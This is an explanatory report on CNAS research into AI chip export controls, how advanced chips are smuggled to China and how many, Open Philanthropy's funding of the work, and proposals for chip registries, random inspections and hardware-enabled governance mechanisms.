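# CNAS research on AI chip export controls and its funding by Open Philanthropy

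## Who funded the research, and which export rules did it address?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that works on defense and foreign policy. Between 2023 and 2025 it published a series of papers on how advanced AI chips reach China despite US export controls, and on how inspections or security features built into the chips could stop the traffic. Tim Fist co-wrote all of them. Open Philanthropy, a funder that counts risks from advanced AI among its main causes, supported CNAS's work on AI governance with several grants, and the authors thank it in both of the papers on smuggling. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.)

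Fist worked as a machine learning engineer and then as head of strategy and governance at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company, before he joined CNAS as a fellow. He led the first smuggling paper, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). His co-author was Erich Grunewald, a former programmer who had joined the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group. According to IAPS's notice, also titled *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, the paper builds on an earlier IAPS report.

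The next two CNAS papers, both published in 2024, dealt with the chips themselves. Fist wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* with Onni Aarne of IAPS and Caleb Withers of CNAS. He wrote *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, published that December, with Tao Burga, who worked on it during an IAPS fellowship, and Vivek Chilukuri, a former Senate staffer who directs CNAS's technology program. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Fist, returned to smuggling. By then Fist was an adjunct at CNAS and worked mainly at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. "CNAS research" is therefore a slightly loose label for work by a small group of people at three institutions.

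All of them were working on what specialists call compute governance, which means influencing who can build powerful AI, and how, through the chips it runs on. AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but computing power depends on hardware that has to be manufactured, shipped and installed. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, summarizes the standard argument, which rests on four properties. Large-scale computing power is detectable, since thousands of chips in one place are hard to hide. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical good. It is quantifiable, in chips or in operations per second. And few firms in few countries can make the best chips. CNAS concedes that this approach weakens over time because chips and algorithms keep improving. A developer needs less hardware each year to reach any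 given dangerous capability, so controls aimed at that capability have to keep widening.

### The 2022 rule and the A800

The US government first seriously restricted AI chip exports to China on October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, released a rule requiring a license to send the most capable AI chips there and said it would deny applications by default. In the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS gave mostly military reasons. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up battlefield decisions, design weapons, including nuclear weapons, and monitor its own citizens.

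BIS used two measurements to define which chips it meant. The first was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. The second was processing power, which BIS scored by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The threshold for this score was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both measurements matter for AI because developers train large models on many chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results.

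A chip needed a license only if it exceeded the thresholds for both processing power and link speed, so a company could avoid the requirement by lowering just one. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a variant of its controlled A100 chip for the Chinese market, the A800, with the same processing power but a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The slower links made the A800 legal to sell, and although they are a handicap in a large cluster, Chinese buyers evidently tolerated them. By August 2023, Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion worth of American AI chips that fell outside the controls, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited by CNAS.

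### The 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap on October 17, 2023. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside the first rule could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The new rule dropped link speed as a test. It kept the processing score, under the name "total processing performance", and added "performance density", which is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It also sorted chips into two tiers.

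| Rule | Which chips it covers | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Processing score of 4,800 or more, and link speed of 600 GB/s or more | Get a license for China; BIS presumes denial |
| 2023, upper tier | Score of 4,800 or more; or score of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Get a license for China and dozens of other countries; BIS presumes denial for China and other arms-embargoed countries, and approval for most of the rest |
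| 2023, lower tier | Score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or score of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notify BIS before shipping to China; BIS takes 25 days to review |

The A100 must score at least 4,800, since the 2022 rule covered it, and the A800 has the same processing power. The 2022 rule did not cover the A800 because the chip met the threshold for processing power but not the one for link speed. Under the 2023 rule, a score of 4,800 is enough by itself, so the A800 falls in the upper tier. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials credited the new density threshold with covering the A800 and the newer H800. Based on the text of the rule, a simpler explanation, at least for the A800, is that BIS dropped the link-speed test.

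The density threshold also keeps companies from avoiding the license requirement by splitting a chip into smaller ones. An imaginary chip that scores 4,800 on 800 square millimeters has a density of 6. If it were cut in half, each half would score only 2,400, well under the main threshold, and a buyer could order twice as many. But each half would still have a density of 6, so it would still need a license. CSIS says that BIS lowered the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, which is a little misleading because the lower number applies only to chips with a high density. BIS also left out chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers, such as most gaming cards, unless they score 4,800 or more. Exporters to China can use the notification procedure for the few that do.

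The rest of the revision extended the license requirement to countries chips might pass through, 43 by CSIS's count, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS had learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, told chip designers that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limits in a way that still enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

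Near the end of the rule, BIS asked the public for technical ways to stop a buyer from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train what it called "large dual-use AI foundation models". Chips with such a limit built in could then be exempt from the controls.

In BIS's example, a manufacturer would sell a closed set of up to 256 AI chips that communicate at full speed among themselves, while data could cross the boundary of the set at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key held in a tamperproof component in the silicon. One gigabyte per second is a four-hundredth of the A800's already reduced link speed, and CNAS estimated at the time that training a frontier model took thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. A buyer could train small and medium-sized models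 on one set but would find it very hard to combine several sets to train a large one. BIS asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of cost, timing and demand. It later moved the deadline for comments from December 18, 2023 to January 17, 2024, according to the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

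### Did the research shape the rule?

Fist wrote about gaps in the 2022 rule before BIS revised it. On June 21, 2023, he, Lennart Heim and Jordan Schneider published a commentary in Foreign Policy, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*. They cited reports that blacklisted Chinese organizations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, were getting restricted chips by smuggling them and by renting them through the cloud. They also cited a report that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China, far more than Fist and Grunewald would estimate that autumn. They argued that BIS would have to get more creative. BIS released the revised rule on October 17, and CNAS published the smuggling paper on October 24.

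The dates offer little evidence that the research influenced the rule. The October paper came out after the rule and cites the new controls in its notes, so the published version cannot have shaped it. The research could have had some influence earlier, since Fist and Grunewald consulted export control experts in government while refining their recommendations. But their main proposal was a registry of exported chips with random inspections, and none of the eleven changes that BIS lists at the start of the rule resembles it.

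The June commentary is a better candidate for having influenced BIS, because it came first and BIS took up both of its themes, diversion through other countries and access through the cloud, though on the cloud BIS only asked for comments. BIS attributed what it had learned to "open-source reporting, public comments, and the intelligence community", and in that passage it names no author or outlet. It had 43 public comments on the first rule to work from, and it had been discussing the chip thresholds with its industry advisory committees since 2022. The commentary drew on press reports that any official could read, so BIS may have arrived at the same concerns independently. Showing influence would require more direct evidence, such as a citation, a record of a meeting or an official's testimony.

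The documents link CNAS's research to a government action in one case, and there the government acted first. BIS asked for public comment on hardware limits in October 2023. *Secure, Governable Chips* appeared on January 8, 2024, nine days before the comment period closed, and cites the request as a sign of official interest and a reason for chip companies to start early. CNAS quoted the request again in December 2024.

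### The grants

Open Philanthropy's support for CNAS began with small grants. In October 2020 it recommended $116,744 for work by Paul Scharre on AI and security, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. Scharre, who became CNAS's director of studies, later reviewed drafts of the first smuggling paper. Open Philanthropy says a planning grant of $24,350 in the same month was for exploring possible AI governance projects. A further $101,187 paid for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to prevent miscalculation between states over military AI, according to Open Philanthropy.

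In July 2022, Open Philanthropy announced a large grant to CNAS, initially $4,816,710 over three years. Good Ventures' current entry for the grant, *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*, lists $5,149,398 and dates the change to April 2024. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy advises it on grants.) Good Ventures also records a three-year renewal of $8,324,325 in 2025.

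| Award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| October 2020 | $24,350 | Planning of possible AI governance projects |
| 18-month grant | $101,187 | Working group on risks from military AI |
| July 2022, three years | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance |
| 2025, three years | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance |

The grants total about $13.7 million, nearly all of it in the last two. The descriptions of these grants refer to AI policy and governance, place the work under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", and do not mention chips, export controls or China. Open Philanthropy made the July 2022 award three months before the first chip rule, so it cannot have done so to study how that rule was failing.

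A CNAS program called the AI Safety and Stability Project links the money to the chip papers. CNAS describes it as a multiyear effort on catastrophic AI failures, military testing of AI, and Chinese and Russian decision-making. Its listed aims also include "understanding and shaping opportunities for compute governance". Both smuggling papers include that description, followed by a statement that Open Philanthropy's support made "this project" possible. The phrase could mean the paper or the whole program. Either way, readers cannot tell from the credit which grant paid for the work or how much of that grant went to chips. The July 2022 grant seems the best fit because its three years cover both papers.

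The dates fit the July 2022 grant best, since its three years cover both papers.

In the December 2024 paper, the authors thank its backers, Fathom and DALHAP Investments Ltd (via the RAND Corporation, a large research organization), and do not mention Open Philanthropy. The shared name is not evidence of a link between Fathom and Fathom Radiant, Fist's former employer. The web page for *Secure, Governable Chips* names no funder.

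Open Philanthropy may also have supported that last report indirectly. It recommended $154,801 to Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, for work on AI governance "with a focus on hardware security features". Aarne, the report's first author, did compute governance research at Rethink Priorities before he moved to IAPS, according to his CNAS biography, *Onni Aarne*. The subject and employer fit, but Open Philanthropy did not name any researchers in its grant description, so the connection is only a plausible guess. CNAS also credits Open Philanthropy in a July 2025 report by Janet Egan, so the funder's interest in CNAS's work on computing power extended beyond Fist and his co-authors.

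Every CNAS paper that carries a funding credit includes the same declaration. In it, CNAS claims "strict intellectual independence and sole editorial direction and control" over its work, and says that it takes no institutional positions, does not lobby, and publishes a list of its donors every year. The declaration addresses the worry that a funder might dictate conclusions. It does not address a funder's influence on the choice of subject, and hardly could, since $5 million for AI governance will pay for people who study AI governance. Open Philanthropy's stated concern was the risk from advanced AI in general, while BIS aimed its rules at the Chinese military. Chip controls serve both purposes. Fist and Grunewald made this point in 2023, arguing that measures against smuggling to China would also keep chips from rogue states and terrorists.

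In December 2024, with funding from Fathom and DALHAP, Fist and his co-authors urged the government to promote location verification, meaning any method of confirming where an exported chip is. Grunewald and Fist recommended it again in June 2025, with support from Open Philanthropy. Fist made the same recommendation under different funders, which is slight evidence that the idea was his own.

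## How many AI chips are smuggled to China, and how did CNAS propose to detect it?

Grunewald and Fist retell an account from The Information, a technology news site, of one of the largest smuggling deals that journalists have traced step by step. A company in eastern China wanted 2,400 H100s, then Nvidia's most advanced AI chip, but US rules barred the sale. The company placed a $120 million order through a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold the chips in case Nvidia inspected them. The order was so big that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to a passage from The Information in *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Some weeks after delivery, the chips left for China.

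Smuggling chips is not technically difficult. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can need years to expose it. Nvidia mostly sells its chips to companies that build them into servers and resell them, sometimes through several distributors, so Nvidia often doesn't know where a chip ends up. BIS relies on exporters to screen their customers. According to Grunewald and Fist, in 2025 it had one officer for inspections and investigations across Southeast Asia and Australasia.

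### The 2023 estimates

When CNAS published its first smuggling paper in October 2023, the press had mostly found sales of tens of chips at a time. CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. It thought independent entrepreneurs ran most of the trade. It expected the trade to grow because the chips China could buy legally would fall further behind the best ones, and there would be more controlled chips in the world to divert. CNAS estimated that smugglers linked to China could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they made a concerted effort.

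Much of the paper's analysis came from an earlier IAPS study, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), which modeled two methods smugglers might use in 2025. They could set up many shell companies in several countries, each buying a small quantity of chips from distributors. Or they could use a few real cloud-computing companies as fronts, order in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers, and send a large share of the chips to China. The study estimated that the shell companies would smuggle 1,500 chips a year and the cloud fronts 14,000. Its overall estimate was 5,500, partly because Grunewald and Aird suspected that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

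They got these figures from a Monte Carlo simulation. Nobody knew how many shell companies there would be or how many chips each could buy, so they gave each unknown a range of plausible values. A program picked a random value from every range, calculated the yearly total, and repeated this many times. The spread of the totals was the estimate. It could only be as good as the ranges, many of which were subjective judgments. The 5,500 figure had a 95 percent interval from 150 to 200,000. CNAS gave a similar spread, from hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands, and told readers to take it mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

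### A registry and random inspections

BIS had no reliable record of where exported chips were supposed to be, so it could hardly notice when some went missing. CNAS's main recommendation was a registry of exported AI chips and their owners. Owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed, and BIS would inspect a random sample.

A sample is enough because a large AI cluster needs thousands of chips, and BIS only has to find one of them to start asking questions. Suppose there are S chips in the registry and smugglers have taken N of them. A chip picked at random is still in place with probability 1 − N/S. The chance that n picks all miss the smuggled chips is (1 − N/S) multiplied by itself n times. For a probability p of finding at least one, that chance has to fall to 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives CNAS's formula:

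n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS estimated the stock of exported controlled chips at 1 million in 2023. If 10,000 of those had been smuggled, BIS would need to inspect 229 chips at random for a 90% chance of detecting at least one smuggled chip. Doing this every half-year would take about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one chip in 2,000. If the registry held 10 million chips and 10,000 had been smuggled, BIS would need around 5,000 inspections a year.

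CNAS considered on-site visits the best kind of inspection, but pointed out that a chip is small enough to mail. Every two weeks, BIS would draw a set of serial numbers and tell the owners to send those chips to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. The deadline would be too short for an owner to get a chip back from China first. Staff would check each chip's identity, look for tampering, read the package receipts to see where the chip had come from, and return it within a day or two. If an owner sent nothing, or sent a chip that failed inspection, BIS could investigate, visit the site, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

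CNAS estimated that the inspection program would cost $10.92 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.82 million for 5,000. Nearly all of that is fixed, mostly salaries for 33 people, and each inspection adds $200. The program could handle up to 30,000 inspections a year. A pilot could cost under $1 million if BIS used some of the roughly 1,000 end-use checks it already made annually. CNAS also argued that inspections would barely disrupt data centers, because they probably already replace about 5 percent of their chips each year when the hardware fails.

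The calculations in this paragraph use CNAS's formula but are not CNAS's own. If an inspection catches only half of the smuggled chips it samples, BIS needs about 460 inspections per half-year instead of 229, which is still cheap. The result depends much more on N, the number of smuggled chips the sample is designed to detect. CNAS wrote that smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, yet it designed the sample to detect 10,000. Detecting 100 with the same confidence takes about 23,000 inspections per half-year, which exceeds the plan's capacity and would cost roughly $25 million a year at CNAS's unit costs. Owners would also have to pull out almost as many chips for inspection as they replace for faults. For the Malaysian order of 2,400 chips, 229 inspections would have had a 42 percent chance of including at least one.

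The formula also assumes that the registry is complete and that owners report honestly. Someone who buys chips inside the United States and ships them out under a false label never registers them. An owner can report smuggled chips as lost or destroyed, which takes them out of the draw, although a long run of losses would look suspicious. A shell company may no longer exist when BIS writes to it, in which case BIS would know that the chips were gone but have nobody to penalize.

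In the largest smuggling case so far, which concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, US prosecutors allege that smugglers prepared for inspections. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* summarizes the indictment. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers were already in China. A recording from that December allegedly shows a broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers just before a Commerce Department inspection. CNAS's plan included a plug-in scanner to read the chip's own ID, which should be harder to fool than a person reading stickers.

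The paper also recommended that Commerce consider a license or reporting requirement for high-volume exports, so that sellers would have to screen large customers properly. Its other recommendations were that the US government encourage countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam to verify end users themselves, and that Congress give BIS about $57 million more a year, including the cost of the inspections.

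### The 2025 estimate

By June 2025, Grunewald and Fist had much more press reporting to work with. Their estimate was far higher, at around 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Grunewald and Fist kept the two smuggling methods from the IAPS study but weighted them differently. Cloud fronts had produced the larger estimate in 2023. Because press reports were overwhelmingly about small sellers supplied through shell companies, Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that these sellers were the only major route, a 20 percent chance that smugglers used both, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

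For the shell-company route, they multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 vendors and verified 25, so the authors used a range of 38 to 150. For sales they used 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor per month. The midpoints of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, which makes a little under 120,000 a year. (That check is not in the paper, but it shows where most of the 140,000 comes from.)

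The estimate's weak point is its range for sales per vendor. The low end, 17 chips a month, is about 200 a year, which is the authors' figure for the average vendor in the news reports. Seventy vendors selling 200 chips each would sell only 14,000 a year, a tenth of the median estimate. The authors had a reason to go higher, since journalists had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and large professional smugglers may avoid reporters altogether. But the authors also acknowledged that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a judgment about how much the biggest vendors sell, for which there is little data.

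The estimate for the cloud route was even less certain. The authors assumed that one to ten front companies each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40 to 99 percent of them.

They also searched three Chinese websites, Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao, and found 132 listings for controlled chips: 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Grunewald and Fist say this implies around 100,000 H100s in total. Applying each average to all the listings of its type gives 98,400, so they seem to have assumed the same averages for sellers who didn't state their stock. They call the data patchy and likely unreliable, and some listings may be fake, so the listings are better evidence that a market exists than of its size.

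If the estimate is right, smuggled chips provided about 10 percent (range 1 to 40 percent) of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, and about 6 percent (range 1 to 30 percent) of the computing power it acquired for running them. The rest came from Huawei's chips and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China that year.

Grunewald and Fist recall that their 2023 forecast gave a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, assuming a concerted effort. The new median is 11 times that, and the old one looks much too low. The three large deals mentioned above alone add up to 9,200 chips. The old simulation did allow for hundreds of thousands, so the two papers don't strictly contradict each other, and CNAS was right that smuggling would grow.

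A registry could have narrowed the range quickly. If 140,000 out of 1 million chips were missing, 229 random inspections should reveal about 32 missing chips, compared with two or three if 10,000 were missing. The 2025 paper proposed a related measure, under which owners would notify BIS and provide serial numbers when more than 100 controlled items changed hands or location abroad within three months. It also called for stricter customer checks, location verification, help from the intelligence agencies, rewards for whistleblowers and a bigger BIS budget.

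### Later estimates and known cases

Epoch AI produced the most detailed later estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate was that 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100, were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. For 2024 alone, it estimated 169,000 chips, close to Grunewald and Fist's figure.

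That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's model estimates sales inside China using the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales in 2024. The other half is more independent. It adds up the about 157,000 chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, then scales up that total to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were 80 percent, the total would be much smaller.

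Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for more than 80 percent of those 157,000 chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory found only about 86,000. Subtracting one figure from the other leaves about 50,000 missing chips, and Epoch AI allowed in its model for the possibility that none of them were smuggled.

Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner, for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that the known schemes set a minimum for the total number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI is more careful, probably rightly. It does not treat its tally as a minimum or a maximum, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

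Courts have confirmed far less smuggling. EconoTimes counted five US prosecutions with 14 defendants by December 2026. In one, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI concludes from the plea deal that 1,776 H100s reached China.

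The Super Micro case is much larger. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a scheme involving billions of dollars' worth of servers, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the broker, Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts. Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

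In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers and described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

| Evidence | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Houston case | 1,776 chips | Guilty plea |
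| Super Micro indictment | $510 million of servers | Alleged; one of three defendants has pleaded guilty |
| Taiwan indictment | 74 servers | Alleged |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips | Inferred from imports and inventory |
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 chips in 2024 | Modeled |
| Epoch AI | 466,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 | Modeled |

Government records provide evidence that doesn't depend on what smugglers tell reporters. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These amounts are tiny compared with the modeled totals, but C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade because it could count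 only chips named in the documents. The records confirm the trade's routes and some of its buyers, but give little indication of its scale.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap of more than $3 billion, although trade statistics can disagree for other reasons.

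### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia long disputed that chip smuggling was a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he saw no evidence of diversion (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). When the AI company Anthropic wrote about smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing them with live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed the stories as "tall tales", according to Fortune. In December 2025, Nvidia called a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled chips "far-fetched", though it promised to look into any credible tip (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*).

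Nvidia also told Axios, in *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026), that diversion was "a losing proposition" because the company gives no service or support to smuggled systems. That must make the systems less useful, but evidently they are still worth buying. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Nvidia can also point to cases in which enforcement worked. According to The Daily Signal, Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off the authorities about an alleged plot to buy 750 servers through Thailand, and the purchases appear to have collapsed.

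Huang gave up the broader denial on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted anything or broken the export rules.

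He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. If they clear Megaspeed, almost a third of the chips will be removed from Epoch AI's tally of allegations.

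## How could AI chips enforce export rules themselves?

Once a controlled chip has left the seller, BIS can only try to find it. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed building part of the enforcement into the chip. The chip would work only while its software was up to date and, where export rules required one, its owner had a valid license to run it. They called features like this "on-chip governance mechanisms". The more common term is now "hardware-enabled mechanisms", or HEMs, which also covers hardware around the chip, such as network cards.

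The case for building controls into chips starts from the problems with broad bans. BIS can't keep track of chips after export, so it restricts whole countries. This affects many harmless buyers and gives foreign companies a reason to drop American suppliers, and smugglers still get chips through. If chips could limit or prove their own use, BIS could let most customers in a country buy them and block only the uses it worries about. CNAS also expected the same features to help verify future international agreements on AI. Only the few allied countries in the supply chain for the most advanced chips would have to agree to the features.

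The chips can enforce export rules only if these features withstand attempts to defeat them by the buyers the rules target, who have the most reason to try.

### The security module

The central part of the design is a security module, a small processor on the chip. It checks that the firmware, the low-level software that operates the hardware, is genuine and current. If the export rules require an operating license, the module checks for that too. The license is a digital key for that one chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew it periodically. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip.

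The firmware check lets the manufacturer repair the system after the sale, because an owner who skips an update can no longer use the chip. BIS could also change a rule on chips already abroad by having the manufacturer issue new firmware.

An operating license is more dependable than a command that switches chips off, because it expires on its own. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection. The 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia would have stopped working in China when their licenses expired, if the issuer had known the chips had moved. Otherwise the shell company could have kept renewing the licenses. Because the issuer needs this information, CNAS also wanted a way to track who owns the chips, and inspections where necessary.

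The design also lets an honest owner prove things about a workload without handing over code or data. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. For example, the TEE can record how much computation went into training a model and sign the record with a secret key that stays inside the chip. A regulator who already has the matching public key can then check the signature. This process, called remote attestation, gives a distant party a signed statement that it can trust about what a chip is running or has run. Smugglers are unlikely to volunteer such statements, but legitimate buyers could use them to show that they deserve lighter rules.

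Much of this technology was already on the market. Nvidia's latest data center chips checked their firmware and blocked a return to older versions, and the H100 had a trusted execution environment (TEE). Google was remotely verifying the chips in its own data centers, and some companies sold licenses that unlock features of a chip. But no AI chip had the whole system. TEEs also protected only single chips, while developers train large models on thousands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that the TEEs on AI chips still did not support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

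The largest gap was protection against tampering by an owner with tools and time. CNAS thought leading firms could finish the development work, including this protection, in 18 months to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the same CNAS report for the estimate that it would take a further four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If the firms had started on the day the CNAS report was published, the features would be widespread between 2029 and 2032.

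### How hard will the owner try?

CNAS distinguished three adversarial settings, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses in its analysis. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend a lot but still want to hide what they are doing. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and don't care who finds out.

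How much tampering the hardware must withstand depends on the setting. Tamper-proof hardware can withstand every relevant attacker, given that attacker's skills and budget. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it. It is much easier to build than tamper-proof hardware, and it is enough when inspectors can visit and the owner has something to lose.

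*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* draws on work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell to explain when cheating doesn't pay. The chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, must exceed the expected gain. If a cloud company could make $10 million by tampering with its chips but would lose $200 million in future supply, any chance of detection above 5 percent should deter it. For a buyer who has already smuggled chips into China, the chance that an American inspector turns up is close to zero. Tamper-evidence therefore helps least with smuggled chips, the first application CNAS had in mind.

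CNAS proposed starting with the easier settings. Manufacturers would first use firmware updates to put a simple operating license on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion, as an extra precaution on exports that would go ahead anyway. Next they would make the hardware tamper-evident, for places where occasional inspections are possible. Later generations of chips would move toward being tamper-proof, which would make inspections less important. Meanwhile, the government would pay outsiders to look for flaws, and BIS would rely on the features in riskier countries only as they passed these tests.

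### Link limits, metered licenses and market access

CNAS's second paper on the subject, from December 2024, is shorter and more cautious. CNAS considered location verification ready to use but called for more research on most other mechanisms. It also described two ways to limit what a chip can do.

One way is to restrict high-speed communication to a fixed number of chips, as in the closed sets of 256 that BIS described in 2023. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 500 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, on 40 of these sets, or 10,240 chips, and data can leave each set at only 1 gigabyte per second. In standard training, each set processes its own share of the data, and after every step all the sets pool their corrections to the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each set's corrections come to 1,000 gigabytes, which take 1,000 seconds to send. If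 the computing for each step takes 10 seconds, the limit would lengthen a run of 500,000 steps from 58 days to 16 years.

Running a finished model for customers uses very little of the data allowance. A set that produced a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at about four bytes each, would send out 4 megabytes per second, or 0.4 percent of its allowance. The limit would not affect training a smaller model on a single set either.

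The weak point is the assumption that the sets must pool their corrections after every step, because newer training methods do this far less often. Ansari mentions INTELLECT-1, whose developers synchronized their machines once every 38 minutes. On that schedule the imaginary run would take about 83 days, which would be inconvenient but would not prevent the training. Ansari says that startups have used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, a fiftieth of the size in this example, and that it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier.

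CNAS foresaw that training would change and wanted exporters to be able to adjust the limit after the sale. Lowering it to 10 megabytes per second would lengthen the training run to about seven years and still leave room for the 4 megabytes of customer traffic. But O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question whether a limit can be made adjustable without making it easier to defeat.

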